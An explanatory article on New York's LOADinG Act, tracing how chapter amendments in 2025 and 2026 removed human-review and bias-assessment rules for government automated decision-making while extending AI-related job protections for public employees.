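# New York's LOADinG Act: Hochul's signature, the chapter amendments and implementation

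## What the act required when Hochul signed it in December 2024

The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act) is a New York State law about the software that state agencies use to make, or help make, decisions about people. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Queens Democrat who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, wrote it, and Assemblymember Steven Otis sponsored the companion bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 21, 2024. As signed, it required trained people to oversee automated decisions about benefits and rights, required agencies to test the software for bias and publish the results, and barred agencies from using the software to displace state workers.

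Much of that is no longer law. Hochul signed the act on the understanding that legislators would soon pass a second bill rewriting it, a New York practice known as a chapter amendment. She signed the second bill on February 14, 2025, about ten months before the human-review and impact-assessment rules would have taken effect. It removed those rules, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported at the time, but left the job protections mostly intact.

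### The bill's path through Albany

Gonzalez introduced the bill on June 5, 2023, near the end of her first session. She later said in a Route Fifty interview, *Loading Act's author on New York's AI agenda* (2025), that the bill was originally "closer to the name." The first version, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), would have banned agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver any public service unless the legislature specifically authorized it by statute. A January 2024 version from the New York State Senate narrowed the ban to public benefits and to decisions affecting people's rights, safety or welfare, but still required authorization in law. Neither version protected state workers' jobs.

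On June 3, 2024, an amendment dropped the ban and added the job protections. It let agencies use the systems without going to the legislature, provided a qualified person oversaw them. The act kept its name, although the name no longer fit well. Gonzalez and Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, acknowledged in a newspaper column that October that the act "does not require legislative oversight of automated decision-making tools."

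Both houses passed the new text on June 6, three days after the amendment, according to Open States' *S 7543*. The bill met little visible resistance. The Assembly Rules Committee had approved the companion bill 28–0 on June 5, and LegiScan's *NY A09430* lists a Republican, Matthew Slater, among its sponsors.

The bill then waited six months to be sent to the governor. Legislative leaders can send bills on their own schedule, but they usually wait until the governor's office asks for each one, and her staff often take longer over controversial or legally complex bills from outside her agenda, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). The LOADinG Act reached Hochul on December 19. She signed it two days later as Chapter 674 of the Laws of 2024, with a statement, Approval Memo 97.

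### Which software, and which decisions

The New York State Senate's final print defined an "automated decision-making system" as any software that used algorithms, computational models or AI techniques to automate, support or replace human decision-making. Software that applied predefined rules counted even if it was not AI in the current sense, so the definition would have covered a program that rejected applicants whose income exceeded a fixed limit.

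The definition excluded "basic computerized processes": calculators, spellcheckers, autocorrect, spreadsheets, electronic communications, and tools for internal housekeeping such as ordering office supplies. A closing phrase limited the exclusion to tools that do not materially affect anyone's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or welfare. The drafting is loose, but on one natural reading that phrase applies to the whole list, so the definition would still have covered a spreadsheet that determined who got a housing grant.

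Falling under the definition did not by itself trigger the human-review rule. That rule applied when an agency, or a contractor acting for it, used a system for a function that:

- related to the delivery of a public assistance benefit;
- would have a material impact on the rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare of an individual in the state; or
- affected a right that a statute or the constitution gave an individual.

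For any of these, the agency could use the system only under "continued and operational meaningful human review." Agencies also could not buy such a system before working out how to supervise it. The act exempted the legislature and the courts.

"Public assistance benefit" covered cash assistance, child care, housing, unemployment benefits and many other benefits, but excluded federal programs, even those the state administers. This exclusion is odd because food benefits under the federal SNAP program were the first example Gonzalez and Cilento gave when they argued for the bill. SNAP decisions would presumably still have been covered under the second category, as decisions with a material impact on someone's welfare.

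The act defined meaningful human review as review, oversight and control of the automated process by one or more people who understood the system's risks and limits, were trained to use it, and had the authority to approve, deny or change a decision. The text left unclear whether a person had to look at every decision before it went out. "Oversight and control of the automated decision-making process" sounds like supervision of the system as a whole, while the power to alter "the decision under review" suggests review of individual cases. The difference would have mattered greatly to an agency handling millions of files.

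### Impact assessments, redaction and disclosure

An agency seeking to use a system that needed human review also had to carry out an impact assessment, signed by at least one of the people responsible for that review. It had to repeat the exercise at least every two years, and before any material change that might alter the system's results. The assessment had to cover:

- the system's objectives, and how well it could achieve them;
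- a summary of its algorithms, together with its design and training data;
- tests for accuracy, fairness and bias, including discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability, lawful source of income and other listed traits;
- cybersecurity and privacy risks, public health or safety risks, and foreseeable misuse;
- the sensitive personal data it needed, and how the agency used and stored that data; and
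- the procedure, "if any," for telling people that the system had affected them.

The "if any" matters. Agencies had to describe their notice procedure, but nothing in the act obliged them to have one.

Under the act's strictest rule, if an assessment found that a system produced discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. The act set no threshold for how much bias counted and allowed no period for repairs. This fits awkwardly with the testing rules, which required agencies to outline mitigations for differences in performance between groups and so seemed to allow a system with such differences to stay in use.

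Agencies had to send each assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses at least 30 days before putting the system into use, and had to publish it on their websites. An agency could redact information if it determined that disclosure would seriously harm public health or safety, infringe someone's privacy, or significantly weaken its ability to protect its technology or operations. It could also redact information about systems containing technology to detect or investigate fraud, identity theft, security incidents and other illegal activity, without having to show that disclosure would do harm. In both cases it had to publish an explanation of how it had reached the decision to redact. The act set no penalty for noncompliance and gave no office the job of checking that agencies complied.

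The act also required every agency already using an automated decision-making system to send the legislature a one-time disclosure. The disclosure had to describe the system, its vendors, the date its use began, its purpose, the human discretion it supported or replaced, and the results of any impact assessment. Agencies did not have to publish it.

The disclosure duty, which required agencies to prepare a list, took effect at signing and gave them a year to comply. Everything else, including human review, assessments and job protections, was to begin a year after signing. A published copy of *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402* carried the effective date of December 21, 2025.

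### The job protections

The employment rules were in the same section as the human review requirement but applied more broadly, to any use of an automated decision-making system, whether or not it affected benefits or rights. Such use could not affect employees' rights under existing collective bargaining agreements or the bargaining relationship between a union and the state. It could not lead to anyone's discharge or displacement, including partial displacement through a cut in regular hours, wages or benefits. It also could not change existing employees' civil service status or other terms of employment.

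Two further clauses protected the work employees do. An agency could not transfer employees' existing duties to an automated system, and it could not transfer "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees." The second clause does not name the recipient of the transfer, though an automated system is the obvious reading. Suppose the state created a new grant program and wanted software to process the applications. No one would lose a job or an existing task, but if state employees would ordinarily do that kind of work, the clause would seem to forbid using the software.

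The Civil Service Employees Association, a large public-employee union, called the language "groundbreaking" and said no other state had anything similar. *Unions Reprogram NYS to Do Less With More*, published just after the signing by the Empire Center, a fiscally conservative Albany think tank, quoted that praise as evidence against the law. It cited the fall in the number of state workers in office and clerical roles, from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023, and the replacement of around 2,000 toll collectors by electronic tolling, which also improved air quality and travel times. On this view, the act would have blocked further gains of this kind. The figures do not separate layoffs from posts that the state left empty when people retired, so it is hard to judge how a ban on discharge would have affected them. They are more relevant to the two transfer clauses, which would have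 applied even where no one was laid off.

### The argument before signing

In October 2024, before Hochul signed the bill, Gonzalez and Cilento argued for it in the Albany *Times Union*. Their column, *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*, argued that government decisions can change lives and that automated tools, already used for everything from SNAP to taxes, have known problems with bias, privacy and security. They said 25 states relied on benefits systems from the consulting firm Deloitte, and that errors in those systems had wrongly denied or cancelled people's benefits. They also cited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found it racially biased in 2016, and later research found it no more accurate than an untrained layperson. These are reasonable grounds for worry, though the column described no failure at a New York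 agency. Gonzalez had said that agencies were using automated decisions to issue driver's licenses, award benefits, process low-income housing applications and review taxes, according to Koprowski (2024), in *Legislators Limit Use of AI in Automatic Renewal of Driver's Licenses*. The assessments were meant partly to find out how well those systems worked.

The Public Employees Federation (PEF), which represents about 56,000 public employees, drafted a letter for members to send to Hochul. Its legislative director, Patrick Lyons, said the bill was mainly a transparency measure and that a discriminatory program is easier to fix before launch than afterward. The Empire Center replied that the concern for the public was a pretext, and quoted a PEF officer who had told lawmakers in October, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems." The bill served both motives, which are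 compatible.

Two former deputy commissioners of the tax department, Argi O'Leary and Bill Comiskey, raised the most specific objection when they spoke to Williams (2024) for *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations*. O'Leary said the definition would cover the automated business rules that the department uses to process returns, issue refunds, choose audits and collect debts. She was almost certainly right, because the definition included the words "predefined rules." The department had used a predictive system to pick out suspicious returns since 2003. It credited that system, along with other programs and a team of fraud specialists, with stopping more than $400 million in incorrect refunds in 2013. Comiskey called the bill "overkill" and said assessing so many tools would burden the department for little purpose, since employees have the final say on what a taxpayer owes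 and the taxpayer can contest it.

O'Leary's other complaint was that fraud schemes change during the filing season, so the department would have to hold up returns or pay fraudsters if each new filter needed an assessment and a 30-day wait. The act clearly required a new assessment before a material change, but it tied the 30 days to the "implementation" of a system, and it is unclear whether adding a filter to an existing system would count. She also thought it "unworkable" for a person to check each output before the agency acted on it, if that was what human review meant. The fraud exception would not have solved either problem, because it let an agency redact an assessment but not postpone or skip one.

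Adam Thimmesch, a tax professor at the University of Nebraska, told Williams that human decisions are biased too, and that an automated system might be less biased than the staff it assists. "If you compare it against perfection, you're going to end up not adopting anything," he said. The act's duty to shut down any system with biased outcomes was open to this criticism because it applied even if people's earlier decisions had been more biased.

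### Approval Memo 97 and the chapter amendment

Hochul signed the bill under an agreement that the legislature would later amend it. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, a guide from the government-reform group Reinvent Albany, describes how this process works. The governor, the leaders of both houses, the bill's sponsors and their staffs negotiate changes in private. The governor then signs the original bill and usually describes the changes in general terms in an approval memo. The legislature passes a second bill with the agreed changes, most often between January and March, and the original text remains the law until the governor signs that bill too. The agreement is informal, but Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which anyone had stopped or vetoed a chapter amendment.

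Chapter amendments let a governor avoid the headlines that follow the veto of a popular bill. They also keep legislators friendly, a benefit political insiders described in City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021). Sponsors accept the changes because they may otherwise get nothing. "Sometimes you got to swallow it," then-Senator Diane Savino said of an earlier deal. Some amendments correct a wrong cross-reference, while others gut the bill, as Reinvent Albany warned.

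Hochul uses the method often. In 2025 she vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that passed and negotiated amendments to about 88 others, according to totals in New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). The article said she had used her bill-signing powers more aggressively than any recent predecessor. In 2024 she vetoed fewer bills and negotiated amendments to more. LegiScan records an Approval Memo 101 on December 26, 2024, five days after the LOADinG Act's number 97. Governors Eliot Spitzer and David Paterson never issued more than 53 such memos in a year.

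The full text of Memo 97 is not readily available online, so Hochul's reasons are known only from the passages that others quoted. *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI* (Justin, 2024), a *Times Union* report, has the fullest passage. Hochul wrote that workers should have a chance to shape the technology as well as benefit from it, and that "changes were necessary" so that the state regulated automated decision-making "appropriately." She named two changes, which were to clarify the disclosures about "automated employment decision-making tools" and AI systems, and to make sure that the use of AI could not affect employees' rights under existing collective bargaining agreements.

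The second of these was already in the bill. The first uses the phrase "automated employment decision-making tools," which appears nowhere in the act she was signing and comes from its replacement. None of the quoted passages mentions dropping human review or impact assessments, and it is unknown whether she explained this elsewhere in the memo.

Few people outside the negotiations could have guessed how large the changes would be. The Empire Center, a critic of the bill, thought Hochul was asking for technical changes. Justin quoted her on the need for changes but still reported that agencies would have to publish assessments every two years. ABC News' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI*, published the week after the signing, listed the assessments, the human monitoring and the job protections as requirements of the new law and did not mention an amendment.

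## What the February 2025 amendments removed, kept and added

Gonzalez and Otis filed the promised second bill, S822/A433, on January 8, 2025, 18 days after Hochul signed the first. PRIA's *New York S 822* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists votes of 21–0 in the Senate Rules Committee on January 13 and 60–1 on the Senate floor on February 10. The Assembly passed the bill on February 12, and it reached Hochul the same day, according to Open States' *S 822* (2025). She signed it on February 14 as Chapter 96 of the Laws of 2025.

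The bill's long title, as printed by the New York State Senate (2025), lists the repeal of the short title, the disclosure to the legislature and the impact assessments. It does not mention the removal of human review, which was probably the largest change. The drafters made that change by replacing wording in sections 401 and 402 of the State Technology Law.

| | 2024 act, as signed | After the February 2025 amendment |
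|---|---|---|
| Scope | Software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, including by fixed rules | Employment tools for the agency lists; AI systems that may "directly impact the public" for the inventory and job protections |
| Human review | Required for decisions on benefits, rights, safety or welfare | None |
| Impact assessments | Before use and at least every two years, published | None |
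| Disclosure | One-time report to the legislature on all systems in use | Yearly web list of employment tools, by each agency that uses them |
| Inventory | None | Statewide list of AI systems, posted every December 30 |
| Job protections | Cover existing and future duties | Cover existing duties only |
| Start date | Disclosure at signing; the rest on December 21, 2025 | July 1, 2025 |
| Expiry | None | July 1, 2028, for the job protections only |

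### What the amendment removed

The February 2025 amendments removed the human-review rule, both as a condition on using a system and as a condition on buying one. They also removed the definitions of "meaningful human review" and "public assistance benefit", which the article no longer used. Sections 403 and 404, which covered impact assessments and their submission and publication, were deleted entirely, along with the duty to stop using a system that produced biased results.

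The one-time disclosure to the legislature was the only duty already in force, and agencies had until December 21, 2025 to comply. The amendment reset the start date of the entire 2024 act to July 1, 2025, and repealed the disclosure duty from that same day, before the deadline.

The amendment also deleted the bar on transferring "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees." The law no longer stopped an agency from launching a new grant program with software processing the applications. *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the deleted clause a protection "without obvious precedent in U.S. public-sector labor law" and treats it as the most that organized labor obtained, though only briefly.

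The amendment also repealed the section that let people cite the law as the LOADinG Act, though its supporters and critics still use the name.

The amendments left press reports of the signing out of date. On December 30, for example, Insurance Journal's *New York State Government to Monitor Its AI Use* (2024) listed the assessments and human monitoring among the new requirements. Hochul signed the repeal of those duties less than eight weeks after signing them into law. Some of the law's supporters also got the amendments wrong. In a June 2025 memo backing a further bill, the teachers' union New York State United Teachers (2025) wrote that the February amendment had required human review of automated systems that use AI, when it had actually repealed that requirement.

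### The employment tools that agencies must list

The 2024 act created Article 4 of the State Technology Law to cover automated decisions in general, but the article now covers only decisions about employment. An "automated employment decision-making tool" is software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques to "materially automate or replace human decision-making regarding employment." The text from the New York State Senate lists pay, hiring, selection for recruitment, discipline, promotion and termination as examples.

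The amendment deleted "support" from the phrase "automate, support, or replace" in the old definition. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 applications for a post and a program ranks them for a recruiter, who reads the top 50. The old definition plainly covered the program. Under the new one, the agency could argue that the recruiter makes the decision and the program only helps. An applicant ranked 1,200th might reply that no person ever considered her, so the program replaced the human decision in her case. Both readings seem defensible to me in ordinary English, and the law contains no test for choosing between them.

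The added word "materially" has a similar effect. The law doesn't define it, so an agency has to judge whether a tool that screens out a few incomplete applications automates enough of the hiring decision to belong on the list.

The amendment also dropped a passage that had expressly included systems applying "predefined rules." The deletion probably matters less than it appears to, because the passage only gave examples and the word "algorithms" is still in the definition. A program that rejects every applicant without a required license therefore still seems to fall under the definition. The drafters expressly excluded rule-based systems elsewhere in the same bill, but did not do so here.

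Any state agency that uses an employment tool must publish a list on its own website by December 30 each year. For each tool the list must include:

- a description;
- the date the agency began using it;
- a summary of its purpose and use; and
- any other information the agency considers relevant.

This is much less than the 2024 act required. Agencies do not have to name the vendor, explain what human discretion remains, or report whether anyone has tested the tool for bias. Only agencies that use such tools have to publish anything, so when an agency publishes nothing, the public cannot tell whether it has no tools or has ignored the law.

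### The AI inventory

The broader transparency measure, the new section 103-e, requires the New York State Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) to keep an inventory of state agencies' AI systems. ITS must post the inventory on the state's open data website every December 30 and send a copy to the governor and the leaders of both houses. Agencies must submit their information at least 60 days earlier, by October 31. ITS decides what they must report, but this has to include the purpose and uses of each system. Agencies must also give ITS any other information or help it needs.

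The inventory is limited to machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, and that may "directly impact the public" when an agency uses them. The definition of these systems lists machine learning, large language models, natural language processing, computer vision and generative AI as examples.

That phrase sounds narrower than its definition. A system meets it if its use would "control, have a material impact on, or meaningfully influence" the outcome of activities affecting the public's safety, welfare or rights. The listed activities include:

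- assessments or decisions about individuals in law enforcement, housing, employment, finance, education or health care;
- decisions on eligibility for government benefits, or about child welfare; and
- the functioning of emergency services or critical infrastructure.

A model can therefore qualify without making any final decision. A fraud score that leads an investigator to open a file would probably "meaningfully influence" the outcome, even if the investigator can ignore the score. A chatbot that only gives office hours probably would not qualify.

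Section 103-e excludes "basic calculations, basic automation," and rule-based systems in which predefined triggers start predetermined actions. The word "basic" does not modify the last item, so even a program with thousands of eligibility rules might be exempt. This largely answers the former tax officials who had objected to the 2024 act. The new definition would exclude most of the tax department's automated business rules but would probably cover a predictive model for picking out suspicious returns.

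The two lists also leave out different programs. The program that ranks job applicants probably belongs in the inventory, because it makes recommendations about hiring, but the agency might leave it off the employment list. The program that rejects applicants without a license belongs on the employment list but not in the inventory. Anyone who wants to know how the state uses software in hiring would have to read both.

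ITS may withhold information if disclosing it would endanger the security of information technology, or if it falls under a Freedom of Information Law exemption, such as those for trade secrets and some law enforcement records. The 2024 act had let agencies redact their assessments on fairly broad grounds but required them to publish an explanation. Section 103-e does not require an explanation, so ITS could leave out details without telling readers.

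The codified text in the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* has an effective date of July 1, 2025. That made October 31, 2025 the first deadline for agencies to submit information, and December 30, 2025 the first publication date for the inventory and the employment lists. Neither duty expires.

### What happened to the job protections

The amendment moved the job protections out of the State Technology Law and into section 80 of the Civil Service Law, which governs layoffs, as a new subdivision 10. It kept most of the wording, including the protection of collective bargaining agreements, the bars on displacing employees and on transferring their current duties, and a garbled final sentence about preserving employees' rights. The protections at first covered only state employees, but a later amendment extended them to local employees.

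The protections also began almost six months sooner than the 2024 act had provided, but subdivision 10 now expires on July 1, 2028 unless the legislature renews it. That gives the unions three years of protection and a reason to lobby for renewal.

The amendments also changed which systems trigger the worker protections. In the 2024 act, the protections applied to any automated decision-making system, including one that ran on fixed rules. Subdivision 10 applies only to AI systems as section 103-e defines them. The drafters reused a definition written for a public inventory to set the scope of job protections. A speech-recognition program that transcribes internal meetings could be sophisticated AI and still fall outside that definition because it has no direct impact on the public. An agency could then use it to replace the people who type the minutes without breaching subdivision 10.

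The Manhattan Institute recognizes this limit but doubts that it will matter much. It argues that, on a narrow reading, an AI assistant that drafts letters for a caseworker might fall outside the definition, since the caseworker remains responsible for the result. But no court or agency has interpreted the terms, and an agency that guesses wrong could face a grievance or a charge before the state's public-employment board. The Institute therefore expects cautious lawyers to treat most AI used near casework as covered. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. It also fits poorly with the brief's broader claim that the law stops AI from performing almost any task civil servants now perform. That claim takes little account of internal work.

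The word "currently" is also ambiguous. If three clerks check permit applications and one retires, the remaining two still perform that duty, and giving part of it to an AI system looks like a forbidden transfer. If all three retire and the agency leaves the posts empty for a year, it is harder to say that employees "currently" perform the work. The Manhattan Institute reads the clause as ruling out a gradual shift to AI through retirements, which the text supports more clearly while someone still does the job than after everyone has left.

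### One unemployment claim under both versions

In a hypothetical case, the state Department of Labor trains a model on past unemployment claims, and the model flags new claims that it predicts are ineligible. The department denies the flagged claims unless an examiner steps in.

Under the 2024 act, the department would have needed trained people with the authority to overrule the model. Before launch, it would have had to test the model for accuracy and bias, publish the assessment, and wait 30 days after sending it to the governor and legislative leaders. If the assessment found biased outcomes, the department would have had to stop using the model. It also could not have transferred to the model any screening that examiners already did. Because unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state system, the act's exclusion of federal programs might have applied. As with SNAP, though, the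 rule for decisions affecting someone's welfare would have covered the claim anyway.

After the amendment, the model is still an AI system because it makes predictions that influence eligibility for a government benefit. The department has to report it to ITS, and the inventory should include its purpose and uses. The job protections still bar the department from transferring the examiners' existing screening work to the model. But this law no longer requires anyone to review the denials or test the model, and the department can keep using it even if its results are biased. The law offers a claimant whom the model wrongly flags at most a description of the model in a public spreadsheet, though she may still have a right of appeal under other laws.

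Now suppose the department does the same job with a fixed-rule program that denies any claim if the worker's past earnings fall below a set minimum or a required form is missing. The 2024 act would have applied the same review, assessment and job protections to this program as to the model. Almost nothing in the amended law applies to it. The program stays out of the inventory because it is a rule-based system with predefined triggers, and it stays off the department's web list because it makes no decisions about employment. Since it is not an AI system, subdivision 10 would not prevent the department from giving it the examiners' work, although union contracts and ordinary civil service rules still might.

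There is a reasonable case for treating fixed rules and learned models differently. An official can read a fixed rule, compare it with the statute and correct it, which is much harder with a learned model. Requiring a full assessment of every earnings threshold would also take a lot of staff time. Still, a programmer who sets a minimum too high will make the agency wrongly deny every claim between the correct figure and the one entered. And an agency that mainly wants to reduce its staff now has a legal reason to prefer the older technology.

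### The reasons given

Gonzalez's sponsor memo for S822 is the main official explanation for the changes. According to the Manhattan Institute, the memo described them as streamlining the accountability and transparency provisions and responding to concerns that parts of the 2024 act were unnecessarily burdensome. It also said the bill would codify AI-related labor protections while replacing much of the original framework.

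The burden on agencies is a good explanation for excluding fixed rules, given what the former tax officials had said, but it explains less well why human review was ended altogether. The drafters had a narrower definition available in section 103-e and could have kept human review and impact assessments for the systems it covers. Agencies would then not have had to assess every business rule, and the safeguards would still have applied to the learned model in the unemployment example. It is unknown why the drafters did not do this.

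In a March 2025 interview with City & State, *Loading Act's author on New York's AI agenda*, Gonzalez said Hochul had signed "a chapter version of that bill," which she called "the public sector AI and worker protection law." She emphasized the inventory, the disclosure of employment tools and the job protections, which she described as the first in the nation for state workers facing AI. She contrasted those protections with the layoffs then under way in the federal government. In the published interview, which the outlet edited for length, she does not mention the loss of human review or impact assessments.

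She still supported assessments. In the same interview, she promoted her New York Workforce Stabilization Act, a bill that would require certain private businesses to assess the impact of their AI tools and submit the results to the Department of Labor.

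## The expansion signed in December 2025 and cut back in February 2026

On April 23, 2025, less than ten weeks after Hochul signed the first chapter amendment, Gonzalez introduced a bill to restore much of what the amendment had removed. The Senate passed the bill 59–0 on June 12 and the Assembly passed it 143–2 on June 16, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). It reached Hochul on December 8, and she signed it on December 19 as Chapter 711 of the Laws of 2025, with Approval Memo 86.

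The text of Memo 86, like that of Memo 97, is not readily available online, so Hochul's reasons are unknown. The memo's existence still suggested that more changes were coming, since governors usually describe a negotiated amendment in one. Troutman Pepper Locke's law firm note *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill* concluded that the bill did not appear to have any chapter amendments, but Hochul signed one eight weeks later.

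### What the expansion act required

The final print, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), added an Article 5 on "automated decision-making tools" to the State Technology Law. It defined these tools much as the 2024 act had defined automated decision-making systems, and again made no exception for fixed rules.

The 2024 act had applied only to state agencies. Article 5 applied to nearly every public body in New York, including counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, public universities, public authorities, and police and fire districts. These bodies had to:

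- publish a yearly list of their automated decision-making tools, starting on December 30, 2026;
- carry out impact assessments much like those in the 2024 act, and stop using any tool that an assessment found to be biased; and
- send the legislature a one-time disclosure of the tools they already used, as the 2024 act had required of state agencies.

ITS also had to keep a second inventory, covering state agencies' automated decision-making tools, alongside its AI inventory.

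Article 5's assessment rule was broader than the original because it was not limited to decisions about benefits, rights, safety or welfare. Read literally, it would have required a village that used software to help prioritize pothole repairs to test the software for bias and send the results to the governor. The burden that the former tax officials complained about would have been heavier for a village than for the tax department.

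The act did not restore the rule that agencies could use certain systems only under human review. It defined "meaningful human review" but used the phrase only in the assessment rules, which applied to tools "permitted under section five hundred two" with such review. Section 502 only required agencies to publish lists and did not permit any tools. The drafters seem to have copied the wording from the 2024 act without the rule it referred to.

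An agency could therefore have argued that a tool running without any human review needed no assessment, which would have left the least supervised tools with fewer requirements than the rest. The strongest counterargument is that someone responsible for human review had to sign each assessment, which implies that such a person existed. The Manhattan Institute describes human review as "partially restored," which seems fair.

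The act's effective dates were also mismatched. Article 5 was to take effect a year after signing, but the second inventory requirement took effect immediately. Read literally, the act required ITS to publish that inventory on December 30, 2025, 11 days after Hochul's signature. The agencies' deadline for submitting the information had already passed, and the article defining the tools would not take effect for another year.

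### Job protections for schools and universities

The expansion act also added the job protections to the Education Law for school districts, the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York (CUNY) and community colleges. It extended the protections to cover automated decision-making tools as well as AI systems, so they would again have applied to fixed-rule software.

The school provisions were also carelessly drafted. They barred the transfer of duties performed by employees "of the state or any agency or public authority thereof." A school district teacher is not clearly employed by any of these, so the act protected teachers from dismissal more clearly than it protected their duties from transfer.

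Some unions overstated what the bill did. The Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA) told members in *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025) that the bill extended the protections to local governments. Walker (2026), writing for the Public Employees Federation (PEF) after the signing, also included municipalities. But the job protections in the signed text did not name counties, cities, towns or villages.

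New York State United Teachers wrongly stated in its memo that the February 2025 amendment required human review, and added that the new bill would "expand these protections" to schools and municipalities. A lawmaker who relied on the memo would have thought that state agencies already had to provide human review and that schools soon would.

### The February 2026 amendment

Gonzalez filed the second chapter amendment, S8831, on January 8, 2026. The same day, the state's association of counties (NYSAC) published its *2025 New York State Legislative Session Summary* (2026), which told county leaders that they would have to list their automated tools and submit impact assessments. The Senate passed S8831 on January 21 and Hochul signed it on February 13, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08831* (2026). It became Chapter 86 of the Laws of 2026. The bill's sponsor memo, quoted by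 the Manhattan Institute, called it "a negotiated change to the underlying chapter."

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) repealed Article 5, the second inventory and the disclosure to the legislature. It replaced them with one disclosure duty for local governments, school districts and public universities ("covered entities"). They must publish a yearly list of their automated employment decision-making tools, with the same details that state agencies provide. The first lists are due on December 30, 2026.

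Even this duty applies only "to the extent feasible." The phrase appears twice, once for publishing a list and once for what the list must contain. The law does not define it or assign anyone to decide whether a town's reason for not complying is adequate.

The amendment replaced the set of tools that covered entities must list with a different set. Article 5 had excluded employment tools, presumably because state agencies already listed them, although no such rule applied to local bodies. A school district might use a model to predict which students will drop out, a fixed-rule program to decide who qualifies for a bus, and a program to screen job applicants. Under the expansion act, it would have had to list and assess the first two. Now it has to list only the program that screens applicants, if that is feasible, and the law gives parents no right to learn about the two that affect their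 children.

The amendment extended the job protections to employees of counties, cities, towns, villages and special districts, and corrected the school provisions so that they protect school employees' duties. According to the Manhattan Institute, municipal governments and school districts outside New York City had about 452,000 full-time employees in 2022, and the school districts accounted for over 60% of the total. The amendment also replaced the shared university section with separate ones for SUNY, CUNY and community colleges. But it dropped automated decision-making tools and limited the protections to AI systems as section 103-e defines them, which again excluded fixed-rule software.

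CSEA's January flyer *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described these local protections as law since December 19, 2025, although Hochul had not yet signed the amendment. The union proved more or less right, because the amendment's changes take effect "on the same date and in the same manner" as the expansion act, wording that appears to backdate them.

### What expires in July 2028

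The July 1, 2028 expiry date for the Civil Service Law protections comes from Hochul's first deal. Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reported the date five days after she signed the original act, and also reported that agencies would not have to test systems for their effect on civil liberties.

The 2026 amendment applied the same date to the expansion act by rewriting that act's final section so that "this act" expires on July 1, 2028. Read literally, the new wording ends what the expansion act added, such as the school district protections, but not the sections that the 2026 amendment created. The amendment has no general expiry clause, though the words "in the same manner" may be enough to apply the date to those sections.

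The state's published code reflects the broader reading for at least one of the new sections. The local list duty, in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities*, carries a note that it ends on July 1, 2028. The protections for city school employees, in the New York State Senate's *Continuation in office of boards, bureaus, teachers, principals and other employees*, carry the same note. The list duty for state agencies, in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies*, does not expire, and only its heading changes that day.

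| Provision | Who must comply | After July 1, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | ITS and state agencies | Continues |
| Lists of employment tools | State agencies | Continues |
| Lists of employment tools | Covered entities | Ends, according to the published code |
| Job protections in the Civil Service Law | State and local employers | End |
| Job protections added to the Education Law in 2025 | School districts | End |
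| Job protections added to the Education Law in 2026 | Public universities, community colleges and boards of cooperative educational services | Probably end |

The code's notes are editorial and can be wrong. For example, the same website still lists the repealed second inventory, the New York State Senate's *Automated decision-making tool inventory*, as in force until 2028.

### Whether the law blocks useful automation

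The Manhattan Institute argues that these revisions turned an accountability law into a job-protection law. The legislature twice enacted impact assessments with a delayed start, then repealed them before they applied to anyone, while the job protections spread to more employers. The institute also points out that unions themselves described the law as protecting jobs. The Professional Staff Congress, which represents CUNY faculty, said it had worked with lawmakers on the wording and that the law would protect jobs at CUNY.

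For a county, the law now consists of job protections and a requirement to publish a list of employment tools, which the county can skip if publishing one is not feasible. State agencies still have to contribute to the AI inventory, a public transparency measure that has little to do with jobs.

It is less fair as an account of what the unions wanted. In a July 2025 letter urging Hochul to sign the expansion act, Lyons (2025), PEF's legislative director, wrote about errors in existing AI systems, bias, and the public's need to know which programs agencies use before he mentioned displacement. The New York State United Teachers argued that human judgment should come first in decisions that could alter people's lives. Walker's article quotes PEF's president, Wayne Spence, as saying after Hochul signed that "we have to make sure our members are protected."

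The job protections can also help the public indirectly. If an examiner now reads benefit claims, the agency cannot hand that work to an AI system, so claimants keep a human reader. But this protects claimants only where an employee already does the job, and it is a poor substitute for a rule requiring human review.

The brief's larger claim is that the law prevents almost any productivity gain from AI. The law's text supports this on one important point, because the bar on transferring duties is separate from the bar on layoffs and pay cuts. Suppose three county clerks sort housing applications by urgency, and the county wants a model to do the sorting so that the clerks can spend their time phoning applicants. Even if the county guarantees their jobs, hours and pay, the law forbids the change because it transfers an existing duty to an AI system. There is no exception for long backlogs,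 or for a model that sorts better than the clerks do.

But the county could probably sort the same applications with a fixed points formula, because section 103-e excludes rule-based systems. The Manhattan Institute mentions that exclusion but says each of the last two revisions broadened the protections. It overlooks the removal of automated decision-making tools in February 2026, which narrowed the protections for every employer they already covered.

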